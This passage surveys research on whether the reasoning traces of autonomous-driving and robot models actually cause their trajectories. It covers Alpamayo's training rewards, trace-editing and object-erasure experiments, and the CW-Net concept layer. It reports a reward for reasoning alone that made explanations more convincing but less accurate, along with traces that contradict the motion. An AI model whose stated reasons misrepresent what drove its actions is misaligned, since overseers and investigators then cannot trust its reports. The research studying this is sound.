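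NVIDIA reports that its labels score 132.8% higher on causal relationships than free-form ones. GPT-5 scored the labels by answering true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples, and its verdicts matched those of human evaluators 92% of the time. The paper does not give the scores behind the percentage, and GPT-5 may favour text from models like itself.

*Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how hindsight affects such labels. A model wrote reasoning for driving scenes with and without the recorded future trajectory, and people rated the results. Half of the texts written with the trajectory contained severe hallucinations, such as a mandatory-turn sign that was not in the scene, against 29% of those written without it. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the reasoning written without the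 trajectory 60.5% of the time and the other version 24%. The harm was concentrated in scenes where the cause was hard to identify, where an explanation would be most useful. The study did not test NVIDIA's labels, and NVIDIA's two stages may prevent some of these errors.

Huang and colleagues also propose a way to train without hindsight. The model first receives only the images, the car's motion so far and a navigation instruction, and has to commit to a decision and its reasons. It then receives several candidate trajectories, one of which closely matches the recorded drive, and picks the one that fits its decision. The reward in training is

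R = R_choice × R_reasoning,

where R_choice is 1 for the right trajectory and 0 otherwise, and R_reasoning is the weighted share of criteria that the reasoning meets, from 0 to 1. A lucky guess with poor reasons therefore earns little.

The order alone made a large difference. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly 28.1% of the time when it received the candidates at the start and 56.6% when it had to reason first. Its accuracy was 76.4% after training with R_choice alone and 77.9% after training with the full reward. The score for its reasoning differed much more between those two versions, at 0.442 and 0.658, which suggests that many correct choices had not depended on good reasons. Huang and colleagues call this score "causal faithfulness", but it measures whether the reasons fit the scene and are coherent, not whether they determined the model's choice.

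A current labelling tool also writes reasons in hindsight. NVIDIA's guide to Alpamayo 2 Super, the largest version, explains how developers can use the model to write reasons for their own recorded drives. By default, the model receives the future trajectory. If a recording has none, NVIDIA's sample code has the model predict a trajectory and then write reasons for it as if it had been observed. A VLA trained on these labels learns to write its reason before its trajectory, even though the reasons in its training examples were written after the trajectories.

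### Training the text and the motion to agree

After supervised training on the labels, a small Alpamayo model with half a billion parameters still missed important parts of a scene, such as construction barriers, and its text sometimes contradicted its motion. In one case it wrote that the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the trajectory stopped halfway and never resumed.

NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own outputs. The model produces several pairs of text and trajectory for the same scene, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. The score has three parts. A large language model compares the reasoning with the label and grades it from 0 to 5. A program gives 1 if the manoeuvre named in the text matches the trajectory and 0 if it doesn't. The third part penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance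 from the recorded path.

| Training | ADE | Reasoning grade | Agreement of text and motion | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reward for reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reward for agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for its reasoning, its reasoning grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the agreement between text and motion fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The explanations became more convincing but less accurate about what the car was going to do, so someone judging the model by its text alone would have seen only an improvement.

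The reward for agreement fixed this, but it covers only the manoeuvre described in the sentence, not the reason given for it. The program compares manoeuvres, so "slow down because of the cone" and "slow down because of the shadow" earn the same reward if the car slows down. The language model checks the reason by comparing it with a label written in hindsight. Even perfect agreement would not show that the text led to the motion, because the network could derive both from the same image features.

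### What NVIDIA reports about the driving

NVIDIA's main result is a planning error up to 12% lower in difficult scenes. The half-billion-parameter model that wrote reasons had an error of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 metres for a version trained only on trajectories. A version that wrote only brief labels for the manoeuvre had an error of 0.928 metres, so about half of the gain came from naming the action. The error measure is also lenient, because the model outputs six trajectories and the test counts only the one closest to the recording. A car on the road could not tell which one that is.

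NVIDIA also ran closed-loop tests in its simulator, AlpaSim, on 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. With reasoning, the car left the drivable area in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% without it. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%. NVIDIA reports this as a 25% reduction, but the difference is about one scene, and the stated uncertainties are two and three percentage points. Excluding rear-end encounters, in which the car was not at fault, it drove 0.87 kilometres between incidents with reasoning and 0.86 without. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

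NVIDIA trained its model on reasons and had it write them while driving. It compared this model with models that did neither, so the gains may come from the training, as with the labelled reasons in BDD-OIA, rather than from the sentence the model writes in a given scene. NVIDIA also reports that a test car drove through city traffic without human intervention, but does not give the distance.

### Which Alpamayo had which training

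NVIDIA renamed Alpamayo-R1 to Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. It followed that model with Alpamayo 1.5, then released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super on 4 August. All the scores below come from NVIDIA itself.

| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 10 billion | 34 billion |
| Reinforcement training | apparently none | yes | yes |
| Error of the best of six trajectories | 1.22 m | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
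| AlpaSim score | 0.73 | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
| Reasoning benchmark | not given | 0.414 | 0.433 |

The documents behind the row on reinforcement training differ. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, an overview from August 2026, describes reinforcement learning as the last training stage for the family in general and quotes the gains from the paper. But its table of models mentions such training only for version 1.5, not for version 1, and Manalu and colleagues, who ran both models, state that version 1 had supervised training only. The paper's gains of 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in agreement come from the half-billion-parameter model, so they should not be attributed to the downloadable Alpamayo 1. The overview also presents the 35% reduction in the simulator as a reduction in close encounters, but in the paper it is a reduction in leaving the drivable area.

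Most of the improvement came between versions 1 and 1.5. Reinforcement training may explain much of it, but NVIDIA also changed the underlying language model. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times as large as version 1.5, but its trajectory error is half a centimetre lower, and the uncertainty ranges of the two models' simulator scores overlap. In its release announcement, NVIDIA claims first place for Alpamayo 2 Super on all the autonomous driving benchmarks it evaluated. In NVIDIA's own results for the reasoning benchmark, however, GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, scored 0.502 and Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433.

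NVIDIA presents the chain of causation as an explanation of why the model chose a manoeuvre, and recommends using it for safety validation. None of the scores in the table test whether it explains the choice. In independent tests by Manalu and colleagues, when Alpamayo 1 or 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, the trajectory ended on that side only about half the time.

The text that users of these models read may come from a different system than the one that drives the car. NVIDIA describes the released Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres and that developers use to train smaller models for the vehicle. *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, also from NVIDIA, suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super to evaluate the smaller models' outputs. If the large model explains what a smaller one did, its explanation is a rationalization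 of another system's behaviour.

### What the text costs in time

Writing out the reasoning may take more time than a moving car has. On NVIDIA's test hardware, a model that outputs only a trajectory needs 29 milliseconds. Adding a 40-token reasoning trace raises this to 99 milliseconds, just under the usual limit of 100. At 36 km/h, the car travels another 70 centimetres while the model writes the trace. Each token takes about 1.75 milliseconds, so an 80-token trace would far exceed the limit, which is a practical reason to keep the chain of causation short.

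In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) made the written explanation optional. Their language-based planner, LAD, receives map data and a list of road users instead of camera images. It produces its plan at a special planning token, which can come right after the scene data or after a written explanation. LAD makes about 20 plans per second without the explanation and about 10 with it. Ghosh and colleagues say earlier language-based planners make 2 or 3.

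A safety mechanism can interrupt the writing and make the model plan immediately, so the text may be missing in an emergency, when an investigator would most want it. This also shows that the model can plan without the text, though the text may still change the plan when it is present. Ghosh and colleagues also combine LAD with RAD, a rule-based planner. They add LAD's trajectory to a set of candidates and score them all with fixed rules. If another candidate scores best, the car follows a path that the text was not written for.

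### Robots that write their steps

Robot arms can often write longer texts before acting than cars can, because pausing causes fewer problems for an arm. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) started from OpenVLA, an open robot model that outputs seven action tokens for each movement of the arm. They trained it to write a reasoning trace of up to about 350 tokens first. The trace contains a restatement of the task, the steps of a plan, the current step, the direction in which the arm should move, and the image positions of the gripper and the objects. The action tokens follow in the same sequence, as in AutoVLA. The success rate rose by 28 percentage points on tasks that required the robot to generalise.

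Parts of a robot's reasoning trace are easier to check than a driver's reason. If the task is to pick up a cup and the trace gives the cup's position, a person can mark that position on the image and see whether it falls on the cup or on a bowl next to it. But a correct position doesn't prove that the action tokens depended on it. When Zawalski and colleagues let people correct the trace in ordinary language, the robot succeeded more often, which is some evidence that the text influences the motion.

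The labels have the same weakness as those for driving. A language model wrote the plan and the reasons with the whole sequence of movements available, so the reasons could draw on how the task later unfolded. The movement labels don't have this problem, because a program worked out the direction of movement from the recording, which shows where the arm went.

Later robot models write less text or split the work between two models. π0.5, from Physical Intelligence (2025), first writes a brief subtask such as "pick up the pillow" and then generates the motion with a flow-matching decoder. *Alpamayo-R1* credits a variant of this model as the inspiration for its own decoder. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) also writes out its steps before it moves, and the company reports that this helps with multi-stage tasks. The model can work with a second one, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which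 plans the whole task and gives it instructions one at a time in ordinary language.

In that arrangement, the robot's actions depend more firmly on the text than in any of the driving systems. If the planning model's instruction is to put the red sweater in the bin for coloured clothes, the other model needs that instruction to determine which garment to move and where. An engineer who finds the sweater in the wrong bin can check the instruction to see whether the planning model chose the wrong bin or the arm failed to carry out a correct instruction. The instruction doesn't show why the planning model chose that bin, and any reason the model gives is open to the same doubts as the sentence about the cone.

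## Testing whether the stated reason changes the motion

Suppose a VLA drives the car that braked beside the cone, and its reasoning trace reads "slow down because of the cone". A researcher can pause the model after it writes this sentence, replace it with "keep going because the cone is outside the lane", and have the model plan from the same images. If the car still brakes, the braking did not depend on the sentence.

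In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues published results from this kind of test on AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, editing the text of a trace to see whether the motion depends on the words. They also erased the object named in a trace from the camera images, then let the model write a new trace and plan a new trajectory, to see whether the words and the motion respond to that object.

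### Editing the text while the scene stays the same

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA and ORION on 799 recorded driving scenes from DriveLM, and AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models on 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. In each scene, the model wrote its own trace and planned a trajectory, a_self. The researchers then replaced the trace with an edited one and had the model plan again with the same images, driving instruction, random seed and record of the car's past motion. The ADE between the two trajectories measures how far the edit moved the plan.

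Part of that distance may have nothing to do with meaning. "Slow down because of the cone" and "reduce speed on account of the cone" give a model different tokens, and different tokens can shift a trajectory even when the sense is the same. To correct for this, a language model, Llama 3.1, also wrote a harmless paraphrase of each trace, and Manalu and colleagues subtracted its effect. For an edit T,

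Δ_T = ADE(a_T, a_self) − ADE(a_paraphrase, a_self).

If an edit moves the plan by 1 metre and the paraphrase moves it by 0.4 metres, the remaining 0.6 metres is attributed to the change of meaning. This difference is negative when the paraphrase moves the plan further than the edit does.

Manalu and colleagues compared five edits. Two of them, deletion and filler, test whether the model needs any text, and the other three change the decision stated in the text.

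| Edit | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Resume speed since the toll gate signal turns green" | Nothing |
| Filler | "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention" | Full stops and line breaks of the same length |
| Mistake (a language model rewrites the decision) | "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" | The same sentence with left and right exchanged |
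| Negation (a fixed template contradicts the decision) | An instruction to stop for a pedestrian | A statement that the path is clear and the car should keep its speed |
| Swap (a decision from another scene) | "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps" | A sentence about accelerating to keep up with the car in front |

For comparison, Manalu and colleagues also measured how far the plan moved when they blanked out the cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5, it moved 3.28 metres. The mistake edit, which reverses the stated decision, moved the same model's plan 0.639 metres more than the paraphrase did. That difference is about 19% of the effect of blanking out the cameras.

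### How far each edit moved the plan

The values below are in metres. All but the last column are distances beyond the paraphrase.

| Model and scenes | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
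| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Deleting the text or replacing it with filler changed the plans of AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Averaged over the two models, the first two edits had 15.65% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and the three changes of meaning had 3.26%. For ORION, the mistake edit moved the plan slightly less than a paraphrase did. AutoVLA still depends on its text, since deleting it on PhysicalAI-AV had about a quarter of the effect of blanking the cameras, more than any edit had on Alpamayo 1.5.

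The comparison is a little unfair to AutoVLA and ORION. The edits that changed the meaning replaced the whole trace in the Alpamayo models, but only the block that gives the reason for the action in AutoVLA and only the justification that follows the recommended action in ORION. The remaining text could still have supported the original decision.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the stated reason. The three edits that changed the decision each had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the reason moved the plan only half a centimetre further than rewording it did. A contrary reason can therefore change the plan, but the model hardly needs a written reason to produce one. If the car beside the cone worked this way, it would probably have braked without writing anything.

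Alpamayo 1 was less consistent. The mistake edit had 15% of the effect of blanking the cameras, but the swap and negation edits had about 3% or less. The newer version's reinforcement learning may explain the difference, but that version also has a different language model. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version had more training data too.

### Words that work without meaning

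Changing the reasoning to "accelerate" may move the plan by 0.6 metres, but ADE is the same whether the car becomes faster or slower. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber's AV Labs instead measured forward distance in the driving simulator CARLA. They replaced the reasoning of ORION and both Alpamayo models, and checked that putting a model's own text back changed nothing.

ORION's text affects its motion, but through patterns that have little to do with what a reader takes the text to mean. They took a text that the model had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. This shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over three seconds in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. When they shuffled the words at random, the text still shortened the plan in 81.4% of steps, by 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect, to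 0.846 metres. Of the texts they wrote by hand, only the one telling ORION to accelerate made it brake more than usual.

Alpamayo 1.5 changed its planned motion to match the inserted text. A false sentence about a pedestrian shortened its two-second plan by 0.346 metres, one about a car shortened it by 0.391 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.083 metres. On another route, the model kept getting stuck while writing about speed bumps and animals that were not there. It failed to finish in all four attempts, but finished every time once Nguyen and colleagues inserted the instruction to accelerate. Effects on Alpamayo 1 were three to five times weaker. Both models learned from real camera images, so simulated images probably weaken their vision and give the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat these effects as upper bounds.

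Robot arms show some of the same behaviour. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes its reasoning before it moves a simulated arm. Its developers had used reinforcement learning to tie its actions more closely to that reasoning. Removing the reasoning changed the action in 18.6% of cases, and replacing it with gibberish changed the action in 22.2%. Reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", had about the same effect as removing the text (18.8%) and did not measurably change the arm's approach. The robot that Zawalski and colleagues trained, however, succeeded more often when people corrected its written reasoning, so the result depends on the model and perhaps on the kind of correction.

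### Writing left and ending on the right

Manalu and colleagues also ran a simpler check on the unedited outputs. They took scenes where the trace specified going left or right and counted how often the trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo 1.5's did in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance.

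These results conflict with those of the edits. AutoVLA's motion matches the decision it writes, yet editing that decision barely changes the motion. The driving instruction can explain this, because an instruction to turn left is enough to produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. ORION showed the same combination in CARLA, where its stated intention to speed up or slow down was compatible with its motion in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and distance. Nguyen and colleagues point out that someone who saw only this agreement would have judged ORION's text more faithful than Alpamayo's. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) assessed another driving VLA and found no conclusive link between the quality of its reasoning and its performance.

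The coin-toss result for Alpamayo has a possible flaw in its measurement. Manalu and colleagues took the side from the sideways position of the trajectory's last point, and the Alpamayo traces they print are about nudges, small shifts to pass an obstacle within or near the lane. A road can bend by much more than that. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in Alpamayo's 6.4 seconds. On a gentle bend with a radius R of 500 metres, the road itself carries the car sideways by about

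s² / 2R = 64² / 1,000 ≈ 4.1 metres.

If a car nudges half a metre to the left on a road that bends right, it will still end up well to the right, and the test will count its text as false. A car that passes a parked truck and returns to the middle of its lane before the last point could also fail. AutoVLA had an easier task because its left and right trajectories ended a median of 7.06 metres apart on DriveLM, which suggests that many were turns at junctions.

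Bends to the left and right might cancel out over many scenes. If so, the median endpoint for "left" should still lie slightly to the left of the one for "right", but for Alpamayo 1.5 the two differ by 0.01 metres. With 155 scenes, this is weak evidence. If bends scattered the endpoints with a standard deviation of 4 metres and the scenes divided evenly, the difference between the medians would have a standard error of about 0.8 metres, so a half-metre nudge could go undetected. Measuring each trajectory from the centre of its lane would remove most of the problem. Manalu and colleagues show individual scenes in which the text and the path plainly disagree, so some of the contradictions they count are real, but the total is probably too high.

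### What a small effect can mean

Camera blanking is an odd comparison because a driving model has seen few if any black frames in training, and its plan without images may be a sensible guess from the car's speed or may be arbitrary. More importantly, the comparison doesn't show how far the plan would move if the model fully followed the edited text. Replacing a half-metre nudge to the left with one to the right keeps the two paths within a metre of each other, so a shift of 0.639 metres could mean the model followed the text almost fully. But if the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, replacing steady driving with braking at 2 metres per second squared separates the plans by more than 13 metres on average over 6.4 seconds, so the same shift would mean the model barely followed the text. Averaging over both kinds of scene hides this difference.

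Small effects can also add up. Nguyen and colleagues' false sentence about a car shortened a single two-second plan by 39 centimetres. When they inserted it at every step of a closed-loop drive, the car travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did with its own text. A real car plans many times a second, so a trace that is wrong in the same way each time could affect the motion far more than an open-loop test of one plan suggests.

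A weak effect may also mean that the images carry the same information as the text. If the sentence mentions a cone in plain view, editing the sentence doesn't remove the cone from the images, so the planner can still respond to it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a strong visual signal can mask a real contribution from the text. The experiment then shows that the planner did not need the sentence to brake in that scene. The sentence could still determine whether the planner brakes in fog, where the cone is hard to see.

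A weak effect also doesn't prove that the sentence is false. A separate program could read the planner's internal numbers and correctly report that the cone had caused the braking. Editing that report wouldn't change the motion, yet the report would be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The edits can refute a more specific claim, that the car acted on the reason it wrote down. Manufacturers encourage people to believe this claim when they have the model write its reason first.

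### Erasing the object that the reason names

A researcher can also test the cone sentence by removing the cone from the images and letting the model write freely. Manalu and colleagues did this for 157 objects that Alpamayo 1.5 had named, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Software found each object and traced its outline through the frames of every camera that showed it, and people corrected the outlines. An image generator, ObjectClear, then replaced the object with plausible background and removed its shadow and reflections. Five people had rated ObjectClear's edits at 4.61 out of 5 on average, against 3.65 and 3.40 for two other programs. The researchers discarded scenes with leftover clues, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights.

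None of the models kept citing the object after it was removed. This is good evidence that the traces depend on the scene, since a captioner that wrote "because of the car in front" whenever a car slowed down would have failed this test.

The motion did not always change when the stated reason did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 generated an explanation that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, the explanation changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same. A reader of the new explanation would think the plan had changed. Manalu and colleagues report such cases from inspection and do not say how common they are.

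Even when the text and motion change together, the text may not have caused the change in motion, because the erased truck is also missing from the planner's input. To help separate the effects of text and images, a researcher could pair the edited images with the original sentence, and the original images with the new sentence, then check whether the trajectory follows the images or the sentence.

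Earlier tests suggested that such text depends less on the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, which asks 12 vision-language models questions about traffic scenes with clear, damaged and entirely black images. With black images, OpenAI's GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on questions about what would happen next and what the car should do. On multiple-choice questions about how an object was moving, it answered 59.0% correctly with clear images and 59.5% with black ones, where guessing would give about 33%. People answered 93.3% correctly with clear images.

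The models could do this because the questions contained clues to the answers. A question names the camera and the position of an object, and a model can often guess from those alone which way a car is moving. Xie and colleagues started from a dataset in which "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own behaviour, and they had to rebalance it. Some models did depend on the images. The largest version of Qwen2-VL, for example, fell from 60.0% to 23.5% on the questions about moving objects. DriveBench tests answers, not trajectories, and most of its models were general-purpose, but it does show that a model can give a fluent, plausible answer about a street without receiving a picture of it.

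*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the images the same and describes the change in words, for example by asking what the car would have done if the light had been red. In its tests, driving VLAs either overreacted to such prompts or planned trajectories close to those for the actual scene. Models that answered the causal questions well did not plan better trajectories for the imagined scenes, but with only ten driving models, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

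Damaging the input images can change both the text and the motion, but this doesn't show whether one change caused the other. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, added noise, fog and extreme lighting to 1,996 scenes for Alpamayo 1. When the reasoning trace changed, the trajectory moved 21.8 metres on average, 5.3 times as far as when the trace stayed the same. They propose using a changed trace as a warning that the plan is unreliable. This could work even if the damage affects the text and the motion separately.

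### Training with and without reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) studied this question by training models in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, before Manalu and colleagues edited the text of finished models. Their dataset, DriveMind, has about 50,000 driving samples and separates three kinds of information: camera images, reasoning, and "textual priors", which are the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal written as text. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning and had access to the recorded future trajectory. The researchers trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model with some of this information left out. The scores below are for three-second plans, and higher is better.

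| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images, reasoning and priors without past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images and reasoning, no priors | 54.56 | 79.19 |

A model that planned without any view of the road did as well as one with cameras and reasoning. Removing the priors lowered the open-loop score by 38 points. Song and colleagues concluded that planning in such models relies mainly on the priors and that the reasoning is a by-product, which they call the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis. Reinforcement learning did not change this result, with scores of 92.25 and 91.74 for the version that had all the information.

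Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't settle what a particular model does. Each row of the table is a different network that learned to use the inputs it was given. The blind version learned to extend the car's past motion. The version with images and reasoning may have learned to do the same, or it may rely on its reasoning and happen to reach the same score. Finding out which requires changing the reasoning inside one trained model.

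A revised version of Song and colleagues' paper includes an experiment of this kind, which the objection leaves out. They took the model with all the information, replaced the decision in its trace with an incompatible one from another scene, and had it plan. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene had an equally small effect. The scores measure how good each plan is, not how much the plans differ, so two different trajectories can both score well. But if the model had followed the wrong decisions, the scores would surely have fallen by more than a fifth of a point.

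The version that had also received reinforcement learning was highly sensitive to its priors. Song and colleagues added a sideways speed, equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed, to the numbers in the text. This moved the end of the plan by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the false speed would have carried the car. When they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, the plan switched direction too. In every sample they inspected, the trace still supported the original direction, which was correct.

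The hypothesis has good support for the models that Song and colleagues trained, but it is less clear how far it extends. Their models received speed and past positions as numbers, and over three seconds, continuing the current motion is usually right. A model can score 92.92 on the benchmark without camera images, so the benchmark does little to reward using images or reasoning. ORION's insensitivity to meaning fits the hypothesis, but Alpamayo 1.5 does not fit it well, since contradicting its text changes its plan.

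### When the text overrides the road

A model that acts on its text will also act on text that is wrong. In *GridDriver*, Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into a planner that combines a small language model with a map-like view of the surroundings computed from six cameras. A warning about a pedestrian shortened the planner's three-second plan by 0.48 metres on average. The reduction was 0.46 metres when a pedestrian was present and 0.49 metres when there was none, so the planner did not measurably check the warning against the scene. For a stationary car, "Road ahead is free" lengthened the plan by 0.64 metres where the road was free and by 0.55 metres where it was blocked.

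Some of GridDriver's response to a sentence had little to do with its meaning. When the car was stationary, a generic sentence lengthened its planned path by 0.96 metres. Winter and colleagues suspect that explanations in the training data often appear as a car moves off, and that the model therefore associates any sentence with moving off. Navigation instructions worked more as a passenger would expect, and reversing the turn in the instruction shifted the path 0.65 metres towards the new side.

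In Alpamayo 1.5, the images partly limit the influence of the text. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles on the simulated road while inserting the claim that the road was clear. The claim had less influence when the obstacle was more visually prominent, so the images protect the car less when an obstacle is harder to see.

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) treats the reasoning trace's influence on the trajectory as something engineers can adjust. It cites earlier work in which fewer than half of a driving VLA's traces matched the scene. It also shows a case in which Alpamayo's trace calls for a lane change that is not available, and the car leaves the recorded path to attempt it. The proposed method weakens or amplifies the trace's influence, and it improved driving in open-loop and closed-loop tests. Weakening that influence where the trace is unreliable also makes the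 trace a poorer account of why the car moved.

Winter and colleagues edited text that the model reads before it plans. On GridDriver's own test vehicle, however, they have the model plan first and write afterwards, so that the writing does not delay the driving. A false sentence about a pedestrian therefore cannot shorten the plan, and the sentence a passenger reads did not influence the plan even when it is true.

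## Building the explanation into the decision

GridDriver writes its sentence too late to affect the plan, and models that write before planning can still plan largely from the images. Some researchers have tried to tie the explanation to the decision by changing the driving system. One team made every decision pass through a list of named concepts. Another trained a driving model on the internal records of rule-based planners, and a third rewarded a model for text that agreed with its trajectory.

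### A layer of named concepts

Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) developed the concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, at MIT and the self-driving company Motional, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. Their planner scores a set of candidate trajectories and follows the best one. In an ordinary learned planner, an encoder condenses the sensor data and a candidate trajectory into numbers with no fixed meaning, and a scoring network works directly from those numbers. CW-Net adds a concept layer between the encoder and the scoring network. Each unit in this layer stands for a concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and the scoring network receives only the values of these units.

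Write x for the sensor data, τ for a candidate trajectory, f for the encoder, g for the concept layer and h for the scoring network. In outline,

c(τ) = g(f(x, τ))

score(τ) = h(c(τ)).

A VLA's decoder receives the images alongside the text, so it can ignore the text. In CW-Net, the sensor data can affect the score only by changing a concept value.

Suppose there are only two concepts, and h takes the value for progress along the road and subtracts four times the value for "approaching stopped vehicle". The planner has wrongly registered a vehicle ahead. Driving on has a progress value of 1 and a stopped-vehicle value of 0.8, so it scores 1 − 3.2 = −2.2. Braking has values of 0.3 and 0.1 and scores −0.1, so the car brakes. An engineer can hold the other values fixed and calculate that the car would drive on if the 0.8 were below 0.275. The engineer can't do this for a sentence in a reasoning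 trace, because nobody knows in advance how much the trajectory depends on it.

The training set contained 130 million driving scenes, each labeled with several concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The researchers designed CW-Net to imitate the decisions of existing learned planners so that adding the concepts would not make the car drive worse. Its driving performance differs from that of top planners by less than 1%, according to Motional's account of the project, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026).

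The concept values explain the choices of the planner that contains the concept layer. If a company kept its original planner in control and ran CW-Net alongside it, the values would explain the choices of CW-Net, which imitates the original planner but might reach the same decision for a different reason.

### Three tests with a safety driver

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in control of a Motional test car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. They used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps.

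In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the cause. The researchers removed the cone, and the car still stopped. This showed that the cone was not necessary for the stop but did not reveal the actual cause. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle ahead, though there was none. Tomov reports that the display helped the team predict and eventually fix the behaviour. A captioning program trained on human explanations would probably have attributed the stops to the cone, as the driver did.

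In another test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist. The safety driver took this to mean that the planner had recognised the cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on one, so the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car.

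The remaining track test involved parked cars. It used a variant of the architecture, so it is weaker evidence for the design described here.

The researchers also ran larger online studies with non-experts, using real driving situations from Las Vegas. MIT News reports that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved participants' ability to predict what the car would do.

These results show that the explanations can correct a false belief. They are less informative about ordinary driving, because the track tests used situations where the obvious guess was wrong. When a car stops for a cyclist that its planner has recognised, the obvious guess is right, and a mistaken concept value could lead a driver to reject it. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept. They had tried it in a narrow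 range of situations and with one kind of planner, and drivers needed time to understand the probabilities on the display.

### Where the guarantee starts and ends

Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful and writes, "If the car brakes, it’s because a given concept triggered it." The cyclist test contradicts this, because the emergency system triggered the braking and CW-Net explains only the planner. The display correctly showed that the planner was not relying on the cyclist, but it took a follow-up analysis to find out what had stopped the car. To know why the car braked, a passenger would need an explanation that covers both systems.

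The design ensures that the concept layer's value for "approaching stopped vehicle" helped determine the choice of trajectory, but it does not show why the encoder produced that value on an empty road. Tomov plausibly attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's past training data, but the display could not have shown this. The encoder might have responded to a shadow, a marking on the track or a place that resembled one where cars had stopped in the training data. To find out, an engineer would have to change each of these in turn and watch the concept value, which is the same kind of test that a planner without a concept layer would need.

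A unit may also carry information that its label does not cover, a problem known as leakage. Concept values are usually not just yes or no, and the scoring network can use small differences between them. Suppose the encoder detects debris on the road, but no concept covers debris. To imitate a planner that brakes for debris, the model must still pass that information to the scoring network. It could learn to raise "approaching stopped vehicle" to 0.6 for debris and to 0.9 for an actual vehicle. The car would brake correctly in both cases, but the display would show the wrong reason when it braked for debris.

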